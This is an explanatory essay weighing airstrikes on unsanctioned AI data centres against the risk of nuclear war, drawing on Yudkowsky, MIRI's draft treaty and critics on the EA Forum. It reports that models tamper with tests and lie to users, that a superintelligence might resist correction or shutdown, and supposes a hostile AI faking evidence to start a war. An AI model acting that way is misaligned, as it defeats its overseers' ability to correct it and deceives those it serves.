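# Whether Stopping Unsanctioned AI Training Is Worth Risking Nuclear War

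## The proposal and how the two risks are compared

Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that states should be ready to bomb a data centre to stop the training of a dangerous AI system, even if its owner has nuclear weapons and might use them in response. In the rough scenario they have in mind, most governments have agreed to ban training the most powerful systems. One nuclear-armed state never joined the ban and is now training a system that the others fear could end humanity. Talks and sanctions have failed. The other governments can let the training finish and accept the consequences, or they can destroy the site with conventional missiles or aircraft and accept some chance of nuclear war.

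No such ban exists as of December 2026. TIME magazine brought the question to a wide public in March 2023 when it published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". By September 2026 analysts in Washington were discussing strikes on Chinese data centres for a different reason, which was that China might reach human-level AI first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had proposed an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the paper's author counted bombing among the measures to prepare for.

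### Training and the sites it needs

A modern AI model is a set of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Developers don't write the weights by hand. Training starts with weights that produce gibberish. A program then gives the model text and practice problems, measures how far its answers fall short, and slightly adjusts the weights to improve the answers. It repeats this until the answers are good. The result is a file that its owner can copy. An attack would have to come early because bombing a building does little once copies exist elsewhere.

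Engineers measure the arithmetic used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of addition or multiplication. Training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the growth of AI, estimates in its explainer *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same job. xAI used a cluster equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, which are chips that Nvidia makes for AI work.

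In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty that forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs alone. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted maximum. The researchers chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. They would enforce the treaty mainly through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and hold disruption of a forbidden project in reserve.

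Training on this scale also gives off a great deal of heat. The chips must constantly exchange data, so builders pack them close together. One standard cabinet, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Air cannot carry that heat away fast enough, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it outside to rows of chillers or cooling towers. These stand in the open, where satellites can photograph them.

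Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how analysts turn such pictures into estimates. They identify and measure the cooling equipment, infer how much power the site can use, and check the answer against permits and company statements. About four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It has about 1,037 megawatts for its computers in November 2026, more than the 800 or so that the city of San Diego draws on average. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, not much less than the cluster behind Grok 4. A country some way behind the leaders could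 still train models far above the limit in MIRI's draft.

Companies' announcements are a poorer guide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looked at two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that the announcements did not always match the satellite images.

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, showing that such sites can also be hit. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, the attacks damaged the structures and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems soaked some of the equipment. Replacing a large site is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's 2025 figures put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt at between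 1 and 3.6 years.

The target is less clear-cut than this suggests. A satellite picture shows a building and its chillers but not what the chips inside are doing, and Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using them. An attacker would need spies, intercepted messages or a defector to learn that a forbidden training run was under way. The run may also be split across more than one site. In late 2025 Epoch AI's best guess was that developers would keep training each model at a single site for about two more years, because the sites were growing fast enough, but it called this far from clear.

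### Misalignment, superintelligence and preventive attack

People fear that such a system would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its makers did not intend. The fear arises because training adjusts a model's weights to reward high scores, and a model can score well in ways nobody wanted. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when software passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Scher and colleagues point out that current models do exploit loopholes of this kind, and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Developers cannot correct the goal directly, because nobody knows how to write a particular goal into the weights. When a chatbot is misaligned, the harm is usually limited, and the company can retrain the model.

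Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, would remove that second chance because it could keep its developers from correcting it or switching it off. It might then kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival. MIRI's draft would halt development before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most intellectual work, because AGI that could do AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues offer what they call general intuitions for why success in alignment is far from guaranteed, and do not claim to have proved any of this. Other researchers' estimates of the danger range from negligible to near certain.

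An attack on the data centre would be preventive. In the usual distinction, which Nichols (2009) draws in *Striking First*, a pre-emptive war is an attack on an enemy who is clearly about to strike, while a preventive war is an early attack against a threat that may be only possible or theoretical. Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai is the textbook case of pre-emption, while its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osiraq nuclear facility was preventive. Nichols writes that governments have long accepted pre-emption but have traditionally regarded prevention as unwise and immoral.

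A training run a few weeks from completion is hard to compare to an army at the border, though an advocate of striking could argue that the two threats are equally imminent. The state doing the training may not intend to attack anyone, the finished system may be harmless, and the people who expect it to be deadly are relying on a theory about machines that do not yet exist. The strike would therefore be preventive, which does not make it wrong but does put the burden of justifying it on the attacker.

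### The break-even war risk

Leaving the run alone is dangerous and so is bombing it. One way to compare the two dangers is by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The comparison needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that this training run, left alone, leads to an AI catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future);
- r, the share of that probability that a strike removes;
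- q, the probability of nuclear war that the strike adds;
- L_A, the loss in an AI catastrophe;
- L_N, the loss in a nuclear war.

If nobody strikes, the expected loss from the run is p × L_A. A strike cuts the probability of catastrophe from p to p × (1 − r), so it saves r × p × L_A. The price is q × L_N. Rival nuclear powers run some risk of war whether or not anyone bombs a data centre, and since that background risk is present on both sides of the comparison it cancels out. Only the addition counts. The comparison favours a strike when

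r × p × L_A > q × L_N

and dividing by L_N gives the highest added war risk at which the strike is still worth its price:

break-even war risk = r × p × L_A / L_N

If a training run has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and a strike would remove a fifth of that chance, the strike lowers the risk by two percentage points, to 8%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that reduction prevents 160 million expected deaths. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, an added 8% chance of war would also cause 160 million expected deaths, so 8% is the break-even point. A government would therefore have a reason to strike if it put the added war risk at 5%, but a reason to hold back if it put the risk at 12%.

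The table sets this case beside two others with the same death tolls. All of the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance of catastrophe from the run (p) | Share a strike removes (r) | Expected deaths averted | Break-even war risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 160 million | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 million | 0.4% |
| 95% | 50% | 3.8 billion | more than 100% |

The formula gives 190% in the bottom row. Since that is above 100%, the comparison favours a strike even if nuclear war is certain to follow. The war's 2 billion deaths are still fewer than 3.8 billion. In the middle row, a war risk of one in 200 is too high to justify a strike. Two people could agree on the effects of nuclear war and the chance that a strike would cause one, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the AI. This explains much of the heat in the debate, since someone who accepts the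 bottom row will consider caution suicidal, while someone who accepts the middle row will consider a strike wildly disproportionate.

The break-even war risk depends on both a training run's chance of causing catastrophe and how much of that chance a strike would remove. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the whole question came down to the chance of catastrophe, because at about 1% most people would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged, and above 50% everyone would join the cause. But if a run carries a 50% chance of catastrophe and bombing removes only a hundredth of that chance, because the owner has a second site, the break-even war risk is 2%. A run with only a 1% chance justifies more military risk, up to 4%, if bombing removes all of that chance.

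The estimate of deaths from war needs similar care, because a nuclear exchange may involve a few weapons or most of two arsenals. The loss in the formula has to be an average over all the wars that might follow. An even chance of a war that kills 20 million and a war that kills 4 billion averages about 2 billion deaths. If the expected deaths from AI are 160 million, as in the first case, a government that was sure any war would be the small one would strike even if war were certain to follow. A government that expected the large war would strike only if the risk of war were below 4%. A confident claim that any exchange would stay limited can therefore strengthen the case for striking as much as a high estimate of the danger from AI.

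So far, the AI loss includes only people now alive, which makes extinction four times as bad as the illustrative war. Some philosophers would consider the loss vastly larger because extinction also prevents every later generation. They would get a far higher break-even risk from the same probabilities.

### What the formula omits

A strike can do harm without starting a nuclear war. It kills whoever is in the building, may set off a long conventional war between great powers, and gives other states a precedent for bombing industrial sites on suspicion. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a conventional war that kills 10 million people. That adds 2 million expected deaths from striking, which is about 1% of the 160 million benefit in the first case but a quarter of the 8 million benefit in the second. In the second case, the break-even risk of nuclear war falls from 0.4% to 0.3%.

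The comparison also leaves out the benefits of the AI, which is a larger omission. A training run that does not end in catastrophe may produce something valuable, and a strike that prevents the catastrophe would prevent that too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the downsides of their own treaty. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's article, a reader listed delays to life extension and technological stagnation among the downsides of a halt. Suppose that a well-behaved system would speed up medicine enough to save 100 million lives that would otherwise be lost to the delay, and that a strike lowers the chance of a good outcome by the same share as the chance of a bad one. In the first case, the strike then loses 18 million expected lives (20% of a 90% chance of saving 100 million), and the break-even war risk falls from 8% to about 7%. In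 the second, it loses 9.9 million and saves only 8 million, so on these numbers bombing the site would be a mistake even if the owner had no nuclear weapons.

Unlike the higher-probability cases, the case where the chance of catastrophe is around 1% depends on getting the small terms right, and the least is known about those terms.

If a nuclear war killed 2 billion people, about 6 billion would survive, and some of them would know how AI works. They might build the same system a generation later, perhaps with weaker governments to oversee it. But the war might instead destroy the few factories that make advanced chips and delay the danger for decades. The formula's single number for the share of danger removed has to account for both possibilities. Adding the two losses also counts some deaths twice, since people killed in the war cannot die in a later AI catastrophe. Correcting for this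 slightly favours striking. In the first case, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains after the strike, so in expectation 8% of the war's victims would have died anyway, and the break-even risk rises from 8% to about 8.7%.

Published estimates of danger usually refer to AI as a whole, but a strike hits only one training run. When Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance of extinction, they mean extinction from future advances in AI, whoever makes them and whenever they come. If that danger were spread evenly over ten runs in different places and years, each would carry about 1%. If a strike removes nine-tenths of the danger from the run it hits, then with p at 1% the break-even war risk is 3.6%. Using the experts' 10% for p instead would give 36%, which is ten times too high.

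Stopping one developer may also just change who builds dangerous AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused its AI work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last until the next competitor caught up, probably in a couple of years. These estimates are for pauses, but bombing a data centre would also give other developers time to catch up. If there is a three-in-four chance that another developer brings back the same danger, a strike that seemed to remove 20% of the danger removes only 5%, and the break-even war risk in the first case drops from 8% to 2%. The delay may still be valuable, but only if people use it, for example to make AI safer or to bring the remaining states into the ban.

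The inequality also compares a strike only with doing nothing, but governments would have other options even after diplomacy had failed. For example, against the 10% run, a cyberattack might remove 15% of the danger and add 1 percentage point to the risk of nuclear war, while bombing might remove 20% and add 5 points. Bombing would satisfy the inequality, with a net saving of 60 million expected deaths, but the cyberattack would save 100 million. A strike has to be better than the best alternative, and the break-even figure alone cannot show whether it is.

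Finally, Yudkowsky asked for governments to be known to be willing to strike, which is different from carrying out a strike. If the threat works, the training stops without a strike and with very little added risk of war. If the threat fails, the governments that made it must either back down or attack an opponent who has had time to prepare. The break-even formula applies to that decision. Judging the policy as a whole also requires knowing how often the threat would succeed and whether it would push some states to train their systems where no satellite could find them.

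## The case for accepting a risk of nuclear war

The best-known case for making such a threat comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They are nearly certain that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If the danger is that high, a policy can carry a large risk of nuclear war and still be the safer choice.

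### How the position developed

In the March 2023 TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky argued that governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He wrote that their diplomats should announce that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs. The policy would have to last a long time, because AI had taken more than 60 years to get this far and Yudkowsky thought that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long.

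Some readers thought he wanted to start a nuclear war. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he would threaten to nuke countries that refused to stop. Yudkowsky answered that the allies would use only conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk he meant was the other side's retaliation. He saw no reason to give up the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. (He had once, in an interview, imagined a treaty that the United States and China would enforce with nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn the remark and apologised for it.)

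Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in the same clarification than in the article. He described a case in which Britain, the United States and China believe that a large training run could wipe out humanity, Russia starts building the site for one, and Russia is certain to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. He held that the three countries would still not find it in their interest to let Russia proceed. He conceded that attacking a country for breaking a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, though he counted Israel's raid on Osiraq as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the policy.

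Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the proposal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A passage quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls for a coalition to destroy rogue sites by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement, is milder. It calls for every effort to make the threat clear so that nobody has to carry it out, and adds that saving the human race would justify limited military action, "or even war", if the violator chose to escalate.

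Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Most of the essay argues against private violence, which Yudkowsky considers both wrong and useless, because if an attacker stopped one executive or company, the others would carry on. He contrasts this with the force behind a law, which people can foresee and avoid by obeying. He regards an airstrike on a rogue data centre as lawful force of this kind.

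Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals AI chips and builds a data centre that no inspector can visit. The other powers tell it that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. If it refuses, they attack. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would then use its bombs, because "that wouldn't end well for them". But he thinks fear of those bombs should not prevent the attack, because the project endangers all life on Earth.

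The strike on North Korea is much easier to justify than one on Russia, because North Korea has few nuclear weapons and faces both leading AI powers. A reader can accept it and still think that a strike on Russia would be madness.

### The argument in four steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies.
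2. A ban fails if it exempts even one state that is able to build superintelligence.
3. A nuclear war would leave survivors.
4. So no state should be able to buy an exemption by threatening nuclear war.

Kraus, reviewing the book, thinks the first premise is unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what people will do to protect themselves before one exists. Even if the premise is true, it concerns superintelligence, and the ban also forbids much smaller models. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, over ten times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, according to its *Summary* (2026) of that draft. Since humanity survived all of them, a state that breaks the ban is not certain to kill everyone, even on Yudkowsky's view.

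His best reply is that if the governments tolerate one run because its owner has nuclear weapons, they will have the same reason to tolerate the next. Suppose each forbidden run has a 2% chance of producing a superintelligence that kills everyone. A state that makes 50 such runs then has about a 64% chance of producing one. The argument should therefore use the chance that an exempt state ever ends the world, which can be high even if each run is fairly safe.

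The second premise rests partly on the claim that a superintelligence trained in Iceland would kill people in Ohio as easily as one trained in Ohio. Yudkowsky adds that shutting down 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of humanity. MIRI's governance team describes how an exemption could also cause the ban to collapse from within. Researchers would move to the exempt country, and member states might secretly run projects there. A member that had kept its own chips and doubted that anyone could stop the exempt project might leave the agreement and join the race. If one nuclear-armed state won an exemption, the other eight could also claim it.

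MIRI does not think that every country has to sign. A state without advanced chips can stay outside and do little harm, and a few countries control the supply chain for those chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the coalition, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the best AI hardware.

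A strike can achieve more under a working ban than in an open race, where another developer can take the bombed one's place. Under a ban, the bombed site may be the only one of its kind, and its owner may be unable to buy new chips. Yudkowsky says he was writing about force "to preserve a previously successful ban from disruption", so his argument gives little support to attacking a rival while everyone else's training continues.

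Yudkowsky and Soares mostly leave unstated the third premise, that a nuclear war could not kill everyone. They come closest to stating it in the book's line about data centres killing more people than nuclear weapons. They need this premise because, if a nuclear war could also kill everyone, the choice would depend only on which extinction was more likely.

Even granting all three premises, the conclusion follows only if force would also remove enough of the danger. Take Yudkowsky's Russian case, with retaliation certain, and assume that the project is certain to kill all 8 billion people if left alone. To be worth it, the strike has to remove more than a quarter of the danger if the war kills 2 billion people, and more than half if the war kills 4 billion. A strike that only delayed Russia by a year or two might not remove even a quarter.

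### Stating the threat in advance

Yudkowsky argues that plain speech makes war less likely, because many wars began when one side failed to foresee what would make the other fight. On one account of 1939, Hitler read Britain's warnings about Poland himself instead of having diplomats explain them, mistook the polite wording for weakness, and invaded. Yudkowsky thinks a similar misunderstanding led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990, which brought a massive international response. He concludes that if governments would bomb a data centre, they should say so too plainly to be misunderstood.

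Part of this argument is hard to dispute, whatever one's view of AI. Governments that sincerely fear a training run will attack it whether or not their fear is justified, and everyone, including the target, is better off if the target knows this beforehand. But this only gives governments a reason to announce a decision to use force once they have made it, not a reason to make that decision.

The 1939 example also suggests that even a clearly worded threat can fail because its target does not believe it. Hitler consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. On this account, Hitler knew what Britain was threatening but did not believe it. A leader who thinks the danger from AI is a fantasy may find it just as hard to believe that other governments would risk nuclear war over it.

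The book's supplement partly concedes this. A government that saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power, and a 5% chance of killing everyone, might be reckless enough to go ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even such a government would hesitate if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all said they regarded the project as a threat to their lives. That is plausible, but the list is very favourable to their argument, since it puts the three largest nuclear arsenals on the side of the ban.

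The break-even comparison can be extended from a strike to a standing threat. Let k be the probability that the threatened state defies the threat. If the governments always carry it out when that happens, and q is the war risk that a strike adds, then

added war risk from the threat = k × q

In the earlier case, a project has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people, a strike removes a fifth of that chance, and a nuclear war kills 2 billion. Suppose that a strike adds a 30% risk of nuclear war and that k is 10%, so the state gives up nine times out of ten. The threat then adds a 3% risk of war, or 60 million expected deaths. If giving up removes the whole danger, it prevents 720 million expected deaths, and the occasional strike prevents another 16 million. The threat is well worth making in this case, since it prevents 736 million expected deaths and adds 60 million.

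But once the state has defied the threat, carrying it out would cause 600 million expected deaths from war and prevent 160 million from AI, so the governments would do better to back down. If the state can make the same calculation, it will expect them to back down, and k will rise. In this example, the threat does more harm than good once k passes about 65%.

This difficulty disappears if the governments are nearly certain that AI would kill everyone. If the project has a 95% chance of doing so, the same strike prevents about 1.5 billion expected deaths, so the governments would want to carry it out and the other side would have reason to believe them. This may be why Yudkowsky insists that the great powers convey how frightened they are. The threat works best if they share something like his estimate of the danger and the other side knows they do.

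The added risk of war grows the longer the threat stays in place. If there is a 1% chance each year that some state will defy it, the chance over 30 years is about 26%. If q, the chance that defiance leads to war, is 30%, the added war risk over that period is about 8%. The formula leaves out any war that the threat itself provokes and any danger the threat removes.

### What MIRI's draft agreement allows

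MIRI's November 2025 draft puts the policy into treaty language. Scher and colleagues argue that the policy is justified even if extinction is far from certain, writing that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". They compare this risk with those in the nuclear industry, where regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

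Article XII of the draft allows any member to take "protective actions" on credible evidence that a state or other group is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try, in breach of the agreement. Members may act against targets that never signed and against former members that have withdrawn. Except in an emergency, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. After those, the article permits cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware.

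It also sets limits on force. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and must spare civilians where practical. The attacker has to explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

The safeguards are weaker than they look. A member can attack without permission, and the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards. The Council works by unanimous consent, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. An earlier version of Article XII, published with the book, had the Council report its review to a conference of all members, but the November draft dropped that step. The article also describes the attacks as pre-emptive self-defence, although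 by the usual distinction most of them would be preventive.

The draft is far more guarded about nuclear weapons than Yudkowsky is. Article XII has no provision for a violator that has them, and no equivalent of his statement that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. Scher and colleagues write of "limited military interventions" after all diplomacy has failed. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid war. It argues that states that understand the danger may attack each other's projects with or without a treaty, and that inspections and sanctions give them other options. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which introduces the version published with the book, describes that version as a starting point and admits, "We aren't policy experts."

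The precedents in the draft do not cover attacks on nuclear-armed states either. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which did acquire them, appears only as a precedent for sanctions, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions failed to stop it. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so it would not cover a nuclear-armed state that never joined.

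### If the danger is 10%

Kraus rejects Yudkowsky's confidence but agrees with MIRI that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. However, removing an unacceptable risk can create a larger one. The nuclear industry's safety standards are not enough to choose between these risks, because a 10% chance of a war that kills 2 billion people would also violate them.

The table shows the break-even risk of nuclear war for a strike that halves the danger from the state's AI work, counting only the deaths of people now alive. Each column assumes a different chance that this work, left alone, would kill all 8 billion people. As before, the numbers are illustrations.

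| Deaths if nuclear war follows | 95% danger | 10% danger | 1% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | more than 100% | more than 100% | more than 100% |
| 2 billion | more than 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 billion | 95% | 10% | 1% |

If the danger from unsanctioned AI training is 95%, the size of the war hardly matters. A government would be justified in attacking almost any nuclear power, even if it knew little about how that country would respond. Yudkowsky states the conclusion in this form, which depends almost entirely on the first premise.

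With the danger at 10%, the strike in the North Korean example would still be worth making even if retaliation were certain, provided that North Korea's 50 bombs would kill 20 million people and no other nuclear power joined in. The strike would have to remove only 2.5% of the danger to break even. In the Russian example, the certain retaliation that Yudkowsky imagined would make the strike too dangerous. Russia's arsenal could kill 4 billion people, so the same government should hold back if it thinks the added risk of war is above 10%.

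A 10% danger can justify running some risk of nuclear war, which is what the TIME article explicitly called for, but not a rule against ever granting an exemption in response to a nuclear threat.

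## The case against running the risk

A person can be afraid of AI and still think that this policy would be more likely to kill them than AI is. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a commenter called justsaying said they were "genuinely frightened of AGI" and thought the plan made sense for anyone who puts the chance of doom above 99%. But they called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts the chance below 20%, as they believed most AI experts do. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should make people far more scared of AI than of nuclear war.

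justsaying answered with two questions. How likely is a large nuclear war if the United States bombs a Chinese data centre, and how much of the danger from AI would the bombing remove? In the break-even formula these are q and r, while Bensinger's 15% is only p. Suppose that the war would kill 4 billion people. If bombing halves a 15% danger, the break-even war risk is 15%. If bombing removes a twentieth of it, the figure is 1.5%, and a cautious government would probably hold back. Someone can agree with Bensinger about which danger is greater and still reject the strike.

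The fullest statement of the case against appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Writing the day after the TIME article, titotal (2023), in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, conceded that the proposal might make sense for Yudkowsky, who thinks doom nearly certain. The essay is for everyone else. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

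### An ultimatum to a nuclear power

titotal imagines that Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI threatens humanity and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research. If it refuses, China will bomb data centres in Silicon Valley. titotal puts the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. American officials would suspect a bluff. They would also expect that if they gave in once, China would be back with another demand, and other countries would try the same trick. They might speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defence against nuclear missiles, with less attention to safety than before. When the six months ran out, China would either back down, having gained nothing, or bomb California.

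If titotal is right, k, the chance that a state defies the threat, is at least 99%. In the previous section's example, where the danger was 10% and a strike added a 30% risk of nuclear war, the threat did more harm than good once k passed about 65%. At 99%, it adds 594 million expected deaths from war and prevents about 166 million from AI. But if the danger is 95%, the same threat prevents about 1.6 billion expected deaths from AI, nearly all of them through the strike, so it is worth making even if states almost always defy it. titotal's argument is therefore strong against a government with a moderate estimate of the danger and weak against Yudkowsky, as the concession implies.

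Yudkowsky wanted a coalition, not a single country, to make the threat. titotal thinks this changes little if the nuclear power stays out of the treaty and talks with it fail. RobertM, a commenter on the essay, objected that this would not be blackmail, because a blackmailer who succeeds comes back for more, while the coalition would want only an end to large training runs. That difference is real, but it lies in the coalition's intentions, and the other side would see only a demand backed by bombers. RobertM admitted that today's leaders would probably misread the demand, but hoped that leaders who had lived through the making of such a treaty would not.

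titotal replied by comparing two treaties that differ only in whether they include a clause about bombing nuclear-armed states. The clause matters only if such a state starts building. titotal accepted that it might work after a "warning shot", in which an AI trained on a cluster about as big as the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had killed millions of people. Both sides would then regard such clusters as weapons worse than nuclear bombs. But a government that had watched millions die would also have its own reasons to stop. The clause would be most useful against a government that believed the disaster had happened and thought it could avoid repeating it.

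The 1% figure is a guess, and titotal chose a hard case, in which a lone rival gives orders to the most powerful country in the world. Yudkowsky's later example, in which the United States and China together confront North Korea, is much easier. Commenters also disagreed about who would run a "rogue" site. Greg Colbourn pictured a reckless private group, which the host government would want to shut down as much as anyone. Jason doubted that a private group could find the money and expertise unless its government allowed it. titotal's argument is stronger when the target is the United States, China or Russia, but Yudkowsky is probably right about cases where every great power opposes a country with a small arsenal, although North Korea has defied strong pressure before.

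### What an alarmed world could do instead

Governments willing to risk nuclear war over AI would also be willing to take many other measures. titotal suggests that they could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research and put many times more people to work on it, including the best in every field. They could also impose sanctions on a country that refused to stop the training, cut its internet connections and deny it chips. titotal does not endorse all of these measures but thinks any of them would be far better than risking nuclear war.

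The strike therefore has to beat the best of these alternatives, and the danger it is meant to remove is smaller to begin with. titotal points out that estimates of AI risk depend on what people do about it, so an estimate made in today's world is too high for a world that has mobilised against the danger. If the extra research cut the danger of a run from 10% to 5%, the break-even war risk in the first illustrative case would fall from 8% to 4%.

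How far the danger would fall is less clear. A state that kept training after everyone else had stopped would probably take the danger lightly. It might ignore the new safety research, or lack the people to apply it. The coalition could share its findings, and even a careless government would not want its own AI to kill it. But p for that state's run might still fall much less than p for AI as a whole.

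Most of the replies to titotal concern what happens when milder measures fail. Daniel Eth, another commenter, took Yudkowsky to be proposing a sequence of polite requests, diplomacy, sanctions and military threats, with force only as the last step. RobertM argued that the milder steps depend on the possibility of bombing, because a government that knows it will never face force can endure the sanctions. Larks compared the policy to the law against murder, which society takes seriously partly by having police shoot a murderer who resists arrest.

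Larks's comparison fails on the point in dispute. Police can arrest a murderer because the state threatens what Larks calls "irresistible violence", but a nuclear power can resist. David Mathers objected more broadly that the argument would justify state violence against any threat, while titotal's objections concern this threat in particular. Another reader, dsj, noted that most treaties don't rely on armed force; their members expect that if they cheat, others will cheat too or impose sanctions. UriKatz thought that a treaty on AI could rule out ever starting a nuclear war and still have plenty of ways to punish a violator.

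MIRI's own account of the chip supply supports titotal's argument. If the United States, China and their allies could together keep advanced chips from everyone else, they would not need force to stop most countries. The state most likely to get around the restrictions would be one with its own chip industry, which in practice means a great power, and probably a heavily armed one. Force would therefore be needed mainly against the countries that are most dangerous to attack. The exception would be a country that had stockpiled or stolen enough chips, as North Korea does in Yudkowsky's example.

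titotal shows that a sane coalition would rarely run out of alternatives to risking nuclear war, but RobertM and Eth are right that it still might.

### Acting on false evidence

titotal also fears that a hostile AI could use the policy to start a nuclear war. An AI that wanted to destroy humanity would not need to build anything in a nuclear-armed country. It could fake evidence that Russia was hiding a data centre, in the manner of the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, and let the coalition make demands that Russia could not meet.

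Eth found this very unlikely because the AI in the story can outwit all of humanity and keep itself running without people, yet depends on a nuclear war started on one particular pretext. RobertM added that people facing such an AI would already be doomed, and that a nuclear war would also do the AI considerable harm.

Both replies are convincing about a superintelligence, but the same thing could happen without one. A weaker AI might do it, or a government that wanted a rival's data centres destroyed, or analysts might simply get it wrong, as they did about Iraq's weapons. Mistakes would be easy to make, since satellites cannot show what a site's chips are doing and MIRI's draft provides for a review of the evidence only after an attack. If there is a 40% chance that the site is not training anything forbidden, the expected deaths averted in the first illustrative case fall from 160 million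 to 96 million, and the break-even war risk falls from 8% to 4.8%. The objection is still a reason to demand much better evidence than governments have sometimes accepted.

### Who may impose the risk

titotal's moral objection begins with a country that has no nuclear weapons. Suppose that Uganda builds an AI to find a cure for a disease that afflicts its people. Foreign governments with which it has signed no treaty order it to stop, and bomb it when it refuses. titotal thinks this would be wrong even if they offered to make up the loss in some other way. The essay came out a few months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and titotal reminded readers that the movement had since warned its members against doing dubious things for good ends.

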